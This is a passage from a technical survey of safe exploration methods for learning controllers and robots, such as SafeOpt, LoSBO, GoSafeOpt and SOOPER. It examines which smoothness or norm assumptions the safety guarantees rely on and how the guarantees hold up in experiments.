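Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*. Their theorem covers any kernel whose correlation fades with distance, provided the readings have a mean square of at most 1. For any given number of readings, there is a radius r beyond which the learner cannot certify anything. This limit holds whatever rule the learner uses to choose trials, so it applies to both SafeOpt and the method of Bottero and colleagues.

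In their example, a safety function on a line has two safe regions more than 0.7 apart. The learner has ten readings from one region, with a noise variance of 0.01, and a kernel with a fitted length scale of 0.126. With β = 2, the theorem gives r = 0.563, or about 4.5 length scales. The gap between the regions is larger than that, so the learner can never certify the other region from these readings. Adding readings from the same region barely changed the certified set. The value of r covers the worst case, and the learner's actual reach was shorter.

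If the threshold is far enough below the prior mean, however, the rule certifies points even when the data provide no information about them. With a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1 and β = 2, this happens for any threshold of −2 or lower. This exception is of little use because the designer has then assumed that untried points are safe unless the data suggest otherwise.

Under the theorem, a learner can still spread through connected safe ground, because each new reading extends the area it can reach. But it cannot cross a wide enough unsafe strip, even if the ground on the other side is safe. In this respect, a learner using a Gaussian process explores locally, just as one using a distance bound does.

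Li and colleagues predict safety across the gap using data from a related task, such as a simulation or an earlier version of the machine. They fit one Gaussian process to both tasks, so readings from the related task can support predictions beyond the gap. In their example, the two tasks had similar safety functions, and they used the joint model to certify the second region. The certificate also depends on how the model relates the two tasks.

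### Trying uncertified controllers with a backup

A learner can also cross a gap if it can interrupt a trial that is going wrong. This is possible when the options are controller settings and each trial is a run of a machine. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) was the first paper to tune controllers with SafeOpt. SafeOpt treats each run as a single event that nobody can interrupt, so it needs to certify the settings before the run begins.

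Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, drop this restriction. They define the safety of a run as the smallest margin at any moment during it. Their algorithm has three stages:

1. Use SafeOpt to explore controller settings, always starting the machine from the same state.
2. Explore combinations of settings and starting states, to learn which settings are safe from which states.
3. Try settings from outside the certified set while monitoring the machine. If it comes to the edge of the states for which a safe controller is available, switch to that controller. If the run finishes without a switch, certify the new settings.

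Baumann and colleagues call GoSafe model-free because it learns about controller settings and never predicts the next state. It still extrapolates from the settings and starting states it has tried to ones it hasn't. They prove that all runs are safe with probability at least 1 − δ. GoSafe also finds a nearly optimal controller if the best one keeps the machine within the states for which the learner can find a backup.

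They tested it on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a motor balances by swinging a horizontal arm. The learner tuned two settings, each between 0 and 1. The first stage took 20 runs and the second took 100. In the third, the learner had to interrupt most runs, but it eventually found a separate safe region with a slightly better controller. The pole never fell. A standard method that discourages unsafe trials without ruling them out found a similar controller on both of its attempts, once in 28 runs with 10 falls and once in 18 runs with 7 falls. The standard method used a length scale ten times as long to speed up its exploration, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the safety rules.

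The number of combinations that GoSafe's second stage has to consider can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The operator must also be able to start the machine from any chosen safe state. *Scalable Safe Exploration for Global Optimization of Dynamical Systems* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) replaces this stage in an algorithm called GoSafeOpt. A controller that completes a safe run is also a safe backup for every state the machine passed through, because starting it from any of those states would repeat the rest of the run. One run therefore gives the learner many backups. The same reasoning applies to a closed set of recorded state-action pairs, and in both cases it requires a deterministic world.

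A machine trying new settings rarely passes through exactly the recorded states, so GoSafeOpt adds a distance bound. The learner lets the run continue as long as some recorded state x′ with a safe controller satisfies

l ≥ L · (d(x, x′) + Ξ),

where x is the machine's current state, l is the lower bound on that controller's safety margin and Ξ is the furthest the state can move between two measurements. With l = 0.5, L = 2 and Ξ = 0.05, the machine may be up to 0.2 from the recorded state. Once no recorded state is close enough, the backup takes over.

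Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a robot arm with seven joints. In simulation, they ran it 20 times for 200 trials each. It found several separate safe regions, and on average 99.9% of its trials were safe. All of SafeOpt's trials were safe, but after 200 trials it had found no better controller than the one it started with. GoSafeOpt's failures occurred during ordinary local exploration in a second region, where the researchers suspect safety varied too abruptly for the model.

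The real arm had to follow a path close to a wall. GoSafeOpt completed three sets of 50 trials with no failures. A variant of SafeOpt also had no failures, but GoSafeOpt found much better controllers. By the success run theorem, 150 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 2%, and that assumes the trials were independent and equally risky. The experiments also used a faster test for switching to the backup than the one the safety proof covers.

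### Theory and practice

SafeOpt's proof sets the multiplier by

β² = 2B² + 300γ_t ln³(t/δ).

After 100 trials with B = 2.24, γ = 10 and δ = 0.05, β is about 1,150. With the direct rule, one exact reading of 1 would then certify less than a thousandth of a length scale, or under a centimetre for a rover with a length scale of 10 metres. Later proofs allow much smaller multipliers. The one for GoSafe uses

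β = B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

which gives 3.7 for the same values and σ = 0.1. But this multiplier rises one for one with B, and Bottero and colleagues note that B is generally difficult to estimate in practice.

Most practical applications of safe Bayesian optimisation therefore set β to a constant, such as 2 or 3. Bayesian optimisation uses a probabilistic model to choose each trial, and SafeOpt is one of its safe versions. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues found this pattern when they reviewed 110 papers on real hardware in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026). They write that using a constant often invalidates the guarantee, although the learner may still behave cautiously.

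A constant β limits the risk of each trial rather than the risk of the whole run. With β = 2, a point on the edge of the certified set has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe, even if the model is correct. In fifty independent trials of such points, the chance of at least one failure is 68%. Real runs are usually less risky, because many trials lie well inside the certified set and the results at nearby points are correlated.

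Stenger and colleagues list applications of safe Bayesian optimisation to quadrotors, rotating drives, a Furuta pendulum, walking robots and car steering. Controller tuning with Bayesian optimisation typically involves fewer than ten settings and may need only tens of experiments, whereas model-free deep reinforcement learning typically needs millions of interactions. Much of the difference arises because engineers choose a type of controller that already suits the machine, which leaves only a few numbers to learn, but the learner can then do no better than the best controller of that type.

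A Gaussian process also requires choosing a kernel. Many of the studies fixed the kernel's length scale and variance before the experiment instead of fitting them as data came in, and one reported safety violations caused by wrong values. Stenger and colleagues add that it is not always clear how to choose these values when the function is truly unknown.

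## When the assumed smoothness is wrong

The safety theorems for distance bounds and Gaussian processes guarantee that the learner never fails, or fails only with a small probability, if the assumed constant is correct. If the constant is wrong, the theorems no longer apply, and the learner gets no warning.

Suppose the true L on the rover's field is 0.1 per metre, so that a reading of 0.35 at the landing point certifies the 37 cells within 3.5 metres. A designer who guesses 0.05 would treat all 149 cells within 7 metres as safe. The 112 extra cells may all be safe, but the reading is no evidence of that. With the true L, the margin at 7 metres could be as low as −0.35.

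A designer who guesses 0.2 gets only the 9 seed cells, which the rover already knew to be safe. The rover can still move outwards one cell at a time, taking a reading in each, but it has to stop wherever the margin falls below 0.2.

### Why safe data may not reveal the error

Suppose the rover uses L = 0.05, drives east from the landing point and takes a reading in every cell. The first seven readings are 0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The margin falls by 0.05 per metre, the most that L allows, so all seven readings are consistent with the assumption. The distance test certifies the eighth cell because 0.05 − 0.05 = 0. But the margin there drops by 0.10, to −0.05, and the rover gets its first evidence against the assumption from the failure that ends the mission. A rover using the correct L would have stopped in the seventh cell.

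Safe data can prove that L is too low, if two readings differ by more than L allows, but not that L is high enough, because the ground may be steeper somewhere the rover has not been. The same is true of the RKHS norm. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) explains that the simplest function through a set of exact readings never has a larger norm than the true function, so the readings alone give only a lower limit on the true norm. For example, with a prior variance of 1, the simplest function through a single reading of 1 has a norm of 1, but the steeply falling function in the previous section fits the same reading and has a norm of about 5.

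Safe data may also come from the smoothest part of the function. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, expect the sharpest changes in unsafe regions. In their example, a system's distance from its resting point is multiplied by a constant a at every step. After 100,000 steps, the distance shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its initial value if a = 0.9999, but grows about 22,000-fold if a = 1.0001. A learner that tries only stable settings never observes that growth.

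Methods for estimating L from data exist, but *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) considers them unsuitable where no failure is acceptable. The learner would have to take measurements to estimate L, and those measurements would already have to be safe.

### What happens when β is a convenient number

Fiedler and colleagues studied how replacing the proven multiplier in SafeOpt and its variants with a constant β affects safety. They found constants of 2, 3 and 4 in published work and knew of no earlier implementation that used a proven value.

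To measure the effect, they generated 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10. For each function they drew 10,000 sets of noisy readings, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel and checked whether the function stayed within two standard deviations of the prediction everywhere. On average, it went outside that range in 2,727 of the 10,000 cases, but the number varied greatly between functions, with a standard deviation of 3,882.

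A function can leave these bounds without causing an accident, so they also ran SafeOpt itself. They set each safety threshold slightly below the function's average value, which made part of the range unsafe. They gave SafeOpt a Lipschitz constant 10% above the steepest slope they had found on a fine grid, and ran it 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials per run. When β was 2, safety violations occurred in 3.95% of all runs and in 28.62% of runs on the worst function.

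### Real-β-SafeOpt and the missing norm

Their first remedy, Real-β-SafeOpt, keeps the algorithm but calculates the multiplier from a proven formula,

β = B + (R/√λ) · √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)),

where B is the upper bound on the norm, R measures the noise, λ is the noise variance in the model, K is the table of kernel values between the measured points, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The determinant measures how much information the learner's own readings contain. Earlier formulas used the information gain γ instead, which is harder to calculate and makes β larger.

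Fiedler and colleagues ran this version with three values of B. The table also includes their second remedy, LoSBO. A final performance of 100% means the learner found the function's maximum, and 0% corresponds to the safety threshold.

| Method | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
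| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

When B equaled the true norm, Real-β-SafeOpt had no violations in a million runs, but almost a third of the runs never started. Doubling B raised that share to more than two thirds. When B was a quarter of the true norm, the average violation rate was 0.859%, below the permitted 1%. But the theorem's 1% limit applies to each function, and the worst function's rate was 13 times that. Someone tuning a single machine has only one function, so a low average over many functions gives them little assurance of safety.

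The formula therefore works if the user knows B, but Fiedler and colleagues argue that in practice nobody does. They reviewed the ways mathematicians describe the norm, for instance as a kind of energy that counts rapid oscillations more heavily, and found none that would let an engineer turn knowledge of a machine into an upper bound on it. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that as long as safety depends on this bound, nobody can ensure that algorithms like SafeOpt are safe in practice.

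Choosing a very large B does not solve the problem, because the learner then gets stuck. It is also unclear what counts as large, since a function's norm depends on the kernel. In tests by Wenzel and colleagues, sin(2πx) has norms of 4.5, 21.2 and 64.7 under three kernels from the same family. Another test function has a norm of 1.53 under the roughest of these kernels and an infinite norm under the other two.

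Researchers have nevertheless continued to assume that the norm is known, for example in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025). Many experiments with such algorithms on real machines have gone well. Given this record, the published version of *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* concludes that the algorithms behave cautiously in practice but do not ensure that hard safety limits hold.

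### Relying on a Lipschitz constant alone

The second remedy, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO), takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. The learner certifies an option x′ only if some option x that it has already tried gave a reading y with

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where E is the largest possible error in a reading and h is the safety threshold. This is the distance test for noisy readings, with y − E as the lower bound. The Gaussian process only decides which certified option to try next.

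If L and E are correct, every trial is safe for certain, not just with high probability. An unsuitable kernel or β can slow the learner down but cannot make it unsafe. The method of Bottero and colleagues, described in the previous section, instead removes L and relies on the kernel.

Fiedler and colleagues noticed that E may need to be larger than the true noise limit. If an option has a margin of 0.02 and the error is −0.05, the reading is −0.03. The option is safe, but the reading looks like a violation, so the operator may stop the machine. The researchers therefore set E to twice the noise limit in their experiments.

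Despite this extra caution, LoSBO had the highest final performance in the table. Its Gaussian process used β = 2, which Fiedler and colleagues call too optimistic for functions with a norm of 10. That optimism causes accidents in SafeOpt, but in LoSBO it only makes the learner explore more boldly among options the distance test certified.

LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's proof that the learner eventually finds a nearly optimal option. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some unusual cases, although they did not observe any. Like SafeOpt, it needs a grid of options, which limits it to a few dimensions. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB searches inside the certified balls without a grid, and they ran it in up to ten dimensions.

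Tokmak and colleagues object that the Lipschitz constant L and the noise limit are also unknown, and that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm. The experiments don't resolve this objection, because Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function, which a real user cannot do. With L = 0.05 and exact readings, a rover using LoSBO could fail in the eighth cell like the one above.

Still, a limit on slope is easier to justify than a limit on the norm. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe suggest deriving the slope limit from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. An engineer can also discuss it in ordinary units, such as degrees of tilt per metre, and somebody who knows the ground can dispute it. LoSBO requires guessing only two numbers, and people in the field can check both.

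### Estimating the norm during the run

Tokmak and colleagues keep SafeOpt's reliance on the norm but replace the fixed guess with an estimate that uses the readings. In each round, their learner does the following:

1. Generate 1,000 random functions that agree with all the readings so far, apart from noise.
2. Calculate the norm of each function and sort the results.
3. Discard some of the largest norms and use the largest remaining one as B.

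A formula limits how many norms the learner may discard. With the settings in the experiments, the limit is a little under 80. A neural network also estimates the norm, and the learner never sets B below that estimate, but the proof does not depend on the network.

They prove that the probability that all trials in a run are safe is at least (1 − γ)(1 − δ), where γ is the permitted chance of underestimating the norm and δ covers errors due to noise. This result holds with confidence 1 − κ, because the random functions might be an unrepresentative sample. With their settings of γ = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and κ = 0.01, the guaranteed probability is 89.1%, so up to about one run in nine could include a failure. *PACSBO* (2024), an earlier version of the method, had a guarantee for the norm estimate but no safety proof for the whole algorithm.

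The proof assumes that the norm of the true function and the norms of the random functions come from the same probability distribution. But the designer chooses how to generate the random functions. Each is a weighted sum of kernel functions, in which the readings fix some of the weights and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the distribution the true function comes from, and that their assumption is a prior belief about it. The designer therefore has to guess what kind of function the machine has, instead of guessing B.

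In a test on 200 artificial functions with norms between 1 and 10, the method underestimated the norm twice, well below the permitted 10%. But the test functions were also random sums of kernel functions, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of functions. In another simulation, where the true norm was 5, SafeOpt made unsafe trials when it assumed a norm of 1 and failed to find the maximum in time when it assumed 25. The new method stayed safe and found the maximum. On a real Furuta pendulum, all 30 trials were safe and the controller improved significantly.

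Two papers from 2026 continue this work. In one, Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm by measuring the function on finer and finer grids. As the grid gets finer, the norm of the simplest function that passes through the measurements rises towards the true norm. For many common kernels, theory predicts how the gap shrinks if the true function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. Wenzel and colleagues fit this pattern to the norms from the grids and extrapolate to an infinitely fine grid.

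One version of the method aims for an upper bound on the norm. Wenzel and colleagues tested it in 16 cases with a known finite norm, and in 15 of them the estimate was at least as high as the true value. In the remaining case it was 4.49873 instead of 4.49880. An error this small hardly matters in practice, but it shows that the estimate is not a strict bound. Wenzel and colleagues call the method partly heuristic when the number of readings is finite.

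The method needs exact readings on a dense grid, up to 513 points in one dimension and 6,561 in two, and every point must be safe to measure. It therefore suits functions that a computer can evaluate, such as a slow controller that engineers want to replace with a fast approximation. It cannot be used to find B for a machine that might break during the measurements.

In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) replace the norm with the assumption that they can generate random functions from the true function's distribution given the data so far. For every option, the lowest and highest values among these functions become the lower and upper bounds. The true function may even have sudden jumps, provided that the random functions have them too. The method needs many random functions. For one function on 400 options,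 bounds that hold with 90% probability and 99% confidence require about 8,600 of them.

As in the 2025 paper, safety depends on whether the random functions resemble the real one. The guarantee is also weaker in one respect, because it covers each round separately instead of the whole run. The researchers used this method to tune a real Furuta pendulum without any violations.

### Limiting the share of unsafe trials

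All these methods need an assumption about the safety function because they try to avoid even the first failure. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) avoids the need for such an assumption by allowing a limited share of failures. It uses online conformal prediction, which adjusts a model's uncertainty according to how often its past predictions were wrong.

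Their method, SAFE-BOCP, starts from a safe seed and a Gaussian process, as SafeOpt does, but changes β after every trial. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) gives the update rule as

Δ ← Δ + η · (err − α),

where err is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 otherwise, α is the permitted share of unsafe trials, and η sets the size of the adjustment. A larger Δ means a larger β and a smaller certified set. With α = 0.05, one unsafe trial raises Δ by 0.95η and each safe trial lowers it by 0.05η, so it takes 19 safe trials to cancel out one failure.

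If the learner observes safety without noise, the share of unsafe trials stays within the limit for any safety function. If the observations are noisy, Zhang and colleagues guarantee this with a chosen probability, provided there is a known bound on how often large errors occur. Even if the kernel is entirely wrong, the learner keeps to the limit because it becomes more cautious after making unsafe trials.

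The method learns from unsafe data, which avoids the problem that safe data may not reveal a wrong assumption. The permitted share of failures has to be above zero, and it can be far too high for a machine that nobody can replace. A limit of 5% allows one failure in 20 trials, which is too many when there is only one rover. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a company that tests possible drugs and wants to limit how many turn out to have side effects. A failure in that case does harm, but the company can continue its search.

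### Judging a claim of safe exploration

Anyone assessing a claim that exploration was safe can ask five questions.

1. Which constant did the designers assume? It may be a Lipschitz constant, a norm, a length scale, a noise limit or a distribution of random functions. If a method tries new things, promises no failures and names no such assumption, the assumption is probably hidden somewhere, for instance in the training of a neural network.

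2. Where did the constant come from? Physical limits and independent measurements are good sources. An estimate from the learner's own safe trials may be too low, and a value calculated from the true function is available only in a simulation. It also helps to ask what would happen if the constant were wrong by a factor of two.

3. Did the machine run the bound that the designers proved? The multiplier in the software should match the one in the theorem. If the designers found a suitable β by trial and error, the failures during that search count as well. Fiedler and colleagues point out that a task with hard safety limits leaves no room for a tuning phase.

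4. Does the probability cover each trial or the whole run? If each of 20 trials may fail with a probability of 1%, the chance of at least one failure can be as high as 20%. To keep it below 1% for the whole run without further assumptions, the designer has to limit each trial to 0.05%.

5. What can zero violations in N trials show? If the trials are independent and equally risky, 30 safe trials show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 9.5%. Exploration rarely meets these conditions, because later trials go further from the seed. The rover had seven safe readings in a row before it failed. Simulations can supply many more runs, but the number of different functions matters too. The million safe runs of Real-β-SafeOpt used only 100 functions, so by themselves they cannot rule out violations on up to 3% of functions generated in the same way.

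## Planning with a learned model of the dynamics

The Gaussian processes in the last two sections mostly predicted how safe a place or a controller setting was. A learner can also extrapolate the effects of its actions. It learns a dynamics model and uses it to check whole plans against limits the designer already knows, such as the edge of a track.

Suppose a rover is driving towards a cliff edge at 2 metres per second, and its data are consistent with any braking deceleration a between 1 and 3 metres per second squared on this ground. The stopping distance at speed v is v²/(2a), so the rover needs between 0.67 and 2 metres to stop, and it has to start braking at least 2 metres from the edge. If it first tests its brakes on open ground and stops in about a metre, the new data might narrow the deceleration to between 1.8 and 2.2 metres per second squared. It can then wait until it is 1.11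 metres from the edge to brake.

The test also implies that the rover should stop within 2.5 metres from 3 metres per second, a speed it has never tried. This prediction assumes that the brakes work equally well at higher speeds, which the rover has not tested.

### Pessimism for safety, optimism for learning

The learner keeps a set of plausible models, which contains every dynamics model consistent with its data. With a Gaussian process, the set after n episodes consists of all functions f for which

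|f(s, a) − μₙ(s, a)| ≤ βₙ · σₙ(s, a)

for every state s and action a, where μₙ is the predicted next state and σₙ its uncertainty.

The learner accepts a plan only if the constraint holds under every model in the set, which makes it pessimistic about safety. Among the accepted plans, it prefers one that leads, under at least one plausible model, to states where the models' predictions differ, so it is optimistic about learning. A purely pessimistic rover would always brake 2 metres from the edge and never learn that it could go closer, while a purely optimistic one might try out its brakes right at the edge.

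This approach goes back to *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, by Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017). They define safety as stability and prove it with a Lyapunov function, which falls at every step until the system comes to rest, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. If the function falls under every plausible model wherever its value is below some threshold, a system that starts below the threshold stays below it. As data rule out models, the learner can raise the threshold and certify a larger region as safe.

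The 2017 method is hard to use on a real machine. Wendl and colleagues point out that someone has to reset the system at every time step, and that the method divides the state space into a grid to compute the safe region. Researchers have since tried to remove these requirements.

### How errors grow along a plan

A small error in predicting one step can become a large error by the end of a plan. Suppose the model's one-step error is at most e, and two nearby states move apart by at most a factor L per step. If the planned and real states differ by d, then after the next step they differ by at most L · d + e. After h steps, the difference is at most

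e · (1 + L + L² + … + Lʰ⁻¹).

For a one-step error of 1 centimetre, this gives:

| L | After 20 steps | After 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.8 cm | 9.9 cm |
| 1.0 | 20 cm | 40 cm |
| 1.2 | 1.9 m | 73 m |

If L is below 1, earlier errors shrink at each step and the total error stays below 10 centimetres, but if L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially and long plans soon become useless. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) uses this bound, with the largest possible disturbance added to e.

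Other proofs avoid exponential growth by assuming Gaussian noise and bounding only the expected cost. If two models' predictions differ by much less than the noise, they give almost the same probabilities for the next state. *ActSafe*'s bound on the difference in expected total cost therefore grows with the square of the plan's length, however large L is. But this bound doesn't guarantee that the machine stays close to its planned path on any particular run.

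### A safe place to end every plan

A short plan can pass the check under every plausible model and still end in a doomed state. If the rover is 2.5 metres from the edge and plans only one second ahead, a plan to keep driving at 2 metres per second passes. The rover then ends up 0.5 metres from the edge, but even with the best plausible brakes it needs 0.67 metres to stop.

To prevent this, the learner requires every plan to end in a terminal safe set, where a known controller can keep the machine indefinitely under every plausible model. For the rover, this set could consist of states in which it stands still on firm ground. As in Rosolia and Borrelli's method, the learner can then always finish its old plan if it finds no better one. Their proof assumed an exact model, but the proof here only requires that the set of plausible models contain the true one.

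A backup policy can serve the same purpose without a fixed endpoint if the learner switches to it early enough. Safety filters, also called shields, check an ordinary learner's actions in this way and replace any that fail. The method of Eisele and colleagues is one such filter. *ActSafe* argues that a filter can make exploration arbitrarily bad because the learner doesn't plan to gather the data that would allow bolder actions.

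### Learning without resets

*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* presented an earlier method for a machine whose dynamics are known but whose constraint is not. Such a machine can travel exactly to the state where a measurement is needed. If the dynamics are unknown, the machine may not reach the informative state it was directed to.

Prajapat and colleagues prove that the machine learns something even when it misses the informative state it planned to reach. If the real path stays close to the plan, the machine reaches that state or passes near it. If the path departs from the plan by more than the error bound allows, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere on that path, and the machine has just collected data there. The proof requires the planned state's uncertainty to exceed the learner's target accuracy by a margin that grows with the accumulated error, so longer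 plans give a weaker guarantee.

The SageDynX algorithm requires each plan to meet the constraints under every plausible model and to end in the safe set. This means it always has a safe way back, but it rarely has to take it because it replans after each informative measurement. With probability at least 1 − δ, the machine meets the constraints at every step of one continuous run. The algorithm also finds a nearly optimal policy after a limited number of measurements, though it can only find policies connected to its starting policies by a continuous series of safe policies.

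The theorem requires a bound on the RKHS norm, several Lipschitz constants and a limit on the disturbances. It also assumes that the learner already has an accurate model of the dynamics inside the safe set and can steer between any two states there.

Prajapat and colleagues also ask how many measurements any algorithm would need under similar smoothness assumptions. For the squared-exponential kernel, the number grows at least in proportion to

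(σ²/ε²) · (ln(B/ε))^(n/2),

where σ measures the noise, ε is the permitted error, B bounds the norm and n is the number of state variables. With B/ε = 1,000, the last factor is about 7 for two variables, 330 for six and 16,000 for ten. This is much slower growth than that of the grids in the section on distance bounds, but it is still exponential. A smooth dynamics model reduces the cost of extra dimensions without removing it.

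SageDynX was tested on a simulated drone with six state variables, which had to follow a heart-shaped path despite aerodynamic disturbances, and on a simulated racing car with four state variables. One baseline never updated its model. Another explored for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car before starting the task. Over ten runs of each task, SageDynX's cumulative regret, its total shortfall compared with a controller that knew the dynamics, was about a tenth of the baselines'. This is good evidence that SageDynX learns efficiently, but regret does not measure safety.

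### Limiting the expected cost of an episode

The other recent methods learn in episodes and limit the expected total cost of each one. A policy π is safe if

J(π, f) = E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_{T−1}] ≤ d,

where f is the true dynamics, cₜ is the cost at step t, T is the length of the episode and d is the budget. The designer decides what costs something and how much.

Limiting expected cost is a weaker requirement than never entering a failure state. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01, each episode is allowed up to a 1% chance of a crash, and the risk adds up over the run. A budget of zero would rule out crashes, but it is usually impossible to meet with Gaussian noise, because there is always some chance of a disturbance large enough to cause a crash.

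*ActSafe* starts with policies known to be safe and explores in two stages. In the first, the learner ignores the task and chooses the safe policy that leads through the most uncertain states. In the second, it maximises reward among the policies it has certified. Its theoretical version certifies a policy π if some certified policy π′ satisfies

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d,

where P is the highest expected cost under any plausible model and D limits how much the cost can change between the two policies. This is the distance test again, applied to policies instead of places.

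The theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every episode stays within the budget and that the final policy is nearly optimal among those the learner could reach. But the number of episodes it requires grows at least as fast as T⁶/ε². With T = 100 steps per episode and a permitted error of ε = 10 in the total reward, that factor alone is 10 billion.

The experiments with Gaussian processes needed only ten episodes of exploration. In one, the learner had to keep a pendulum's speed within a limit, and in the other it had to keep a cart near the centre of a track while a pole swung on top. ActSafe stayed within the limits in both tasks. OPAX, an exploration method with no safety rule, broke them, and so did a version of ActSafe that planned with the average model. That version differed from ActSafe only in how it treated uncertainty, so the comparison directly supports pessimism.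 ActSafe ended with less reward than the other two.

### Replacing the worst case with sampled models

A computer can't check a plan against infinitely many plausible models. The experiments in *ActSafe* used the worst of a limited number of simulated runs, and the paper's theorem doesn't show that this is enough. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how many models would be enough.

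Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws M random models from a Gaussian process before learning starts. After each episode, it adjusts any predictions that fall outside the confidence bounds. A policy must keep its expected cost below d − Δ under all M models. If M is large enough, at least one model is probably within a small distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere, and the margin

Δ = ζ · √n · T² · C/σ

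covers the remaining difference. Here n is the number of state variables, C is the highest cost per step and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With n = 4, T = 100, C = 1 and σ = 0.1, a margin of 5 requires a model that is accurate to within 0.000025.

A random model is very unlikely to be that accurate. The required number of models, M, grows exponentially with nB²/2, where B now bounds the norm of the difference between the true dynamics and the initial model. Even without the further term for ζ, 95% confidence requires about 8,900 models if B = 2 and more than 10²² if B = 5. Vignola and colleagues used 30. They call their bound a conservative worst case and report that far fewer models are enough in practice, but with fewer models the theorem no longer guarantees safety.

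SBSRL also changes how the learner explores. It maximises reward, but each policy must pass through states with at least a set amount of total uncertainty. This requirement has no effect if the most rewarding policy already meets it. Exploration ends when no safe policy can meet it.

SBSRL stayed within the limits in five runs each on the pendulum and cart-pole tasks, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded them on both. These runs used a faster sampling method that the proof doesn't cover. In a separate comparison, the sampling method from the proof also caused no violations. A third method, which redrew the models every episode, exceeded the cart-pole budget of 1.5 by an average of about 0.006 in the worst episode.

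### Falling back on a cautious policy

SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, starts with a cautious policy that is safe under every initially plausible model, though it may perform poorly. At each step, the learner proposes an action and adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if the cautious policy takes over after this action. If the total is below the budget, the learner takes the action. Otherwise, the cautious policy acts.

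For example, suppose the budget is 10 and the learner has used 4. It may take an action with an estimated remaining cost of 5, since the total would be 9. If the estimate is 7, the cautious policy acts instead. Early in learning, the estimates are high because the model is uncertain, so the cautious policy often takes over. As the model improves, it takes over less often.

The learner plans in simulation, where an episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over. The learner then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would earn. This gives it a reason to look for safe behaviour that earns more than the cautious policy. A bonus for uncertain states encourages it to gather data.

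Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER stays within the budget in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. They also prove that its total shortfall in reward over N episodes grows more slowly than N. The theorem for ActSafe covers only the final policy, so the learner may perform poorly while it explores.

In the proof, the cost estimate is made pessimistic by adding the model's uncertainty multiplied by a weight. With a discount of 0.99, four state variables, β = 2, noise of 0.1 and costs of at most 1 per step, that weight is 5,940, so an uncertainty of 0.001 would add about 6 to the estimated cost of every step. In the experiments, the weight was tuned instead. In a cart-pole test, larger weights kept the learner within the budget more reliably but earned less reward.

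### From Gaussian processes to neural networks

Gaussian processes become too slow with large amounts of data, and they can't easily handle camera images. For harder tasks, all three methods that learn in episodes use an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained to make the same prediction. They estimate uncertainty from how much the networks' predictions differ.

The neural version of ActSafe learned from images in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with obstacles. The safety limit was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. For the first 200,000 of 5 million steps, the learner collected data without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. Over the whole run, it exceeded the limit much less than three established methods, LAMBDA, BSRP-Lag and CPO, and earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. In three harder tasks with rare rewards, it exceeded the limit once, while moving to a goal.

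Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including two walking robots and a racing car. They trained each cautious policy under slightly different dynamics and then let SOOPER learn under the true ones. SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five tasks, but not all of the baselines (SAILR, CRPO and a primal-dual method) did. They also ran it on a real remote-controlled car that had to drive around tyres to reach a goal. In five runs, SOOPER stayed within the budget and finished with about twice the reward of its cautious policy, which came from a simulator.

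Vignola and colleagues used five networks in place of the 30 sampled models. On five simulated tasks with 25 runs each, SBSRL stayed within the budget in every episode, while MBPO, which has no pessimism, exceeded it on some tasks. They then tested SBSRL on the same type of real car, starting with 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but mediocre policy. In three runs of 75 episodes, SBSRL improved on that policy and stayed within the budget. A version that used only the average prediction had higher costs.

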